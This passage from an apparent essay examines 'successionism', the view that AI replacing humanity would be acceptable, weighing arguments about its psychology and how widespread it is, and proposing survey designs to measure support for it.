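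P(they accept it, if true) / P(they accept it, if false) = 0.10 / 0.10 = 1.

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the probability of successionism unchanged. We would then have to assess the arguments themselves, which we should have done first.

One reader commented that it is bad form to analyse opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about people who fear AI. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat overlapping concerns about how ideas of doom spread. Fear of AI can also make people feel important, because they can see themselves as heroes for warning of disaster.

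### How many people hold it

Samuel writes that successionism is not a fringe view and is becoming highly influential. Faggella, who presumably wants it to be popular, told Carson that he was probably in the only room in the country where most people held it. Both could be right if very few people hold the view but some of them have influential jobs. Guests at a symposium on worthy successors are not a representative sample of AI researchers. Teslo, who had lived in San Francisco for three weeks, writes that many people there regard yielding control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes, but humans could yield control without dying out.

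No sound survey seems to exist of how many people, in the AI industry or outside it, would accept or welcome the replacement of humanity by AI. Small minorities told Coleman and colleagues that human extinction would be good, but this does not measure support for successionism, since someone might want humans gone for the sake of other animals.

A useful survey would ask separately whether people expect AI to replace humanity, whether they would find that acceptable, and whether they would prefer it to a future with humans. It would also specify whether anyone dies early in the scenario and whether the AI is conscious. Researchers could test Kulveit's explanation by putting the same questions to staff at AI companies and to similar engineers in other industries. He expects the discomfort to be strongest among those closest to the work, so successionism should be more common at AI companies.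 However, it might also be more common there because people who already found the idea attractive were more likely to take those jobs.

Rare opinions are hard to measure even with good questions. Suppose 2% of the public truly prefer replacement, and 3% of participants in an online poll answer yes or no at random. The poll would then find about 3.4% in favour, and nearly half of those answers would be random.
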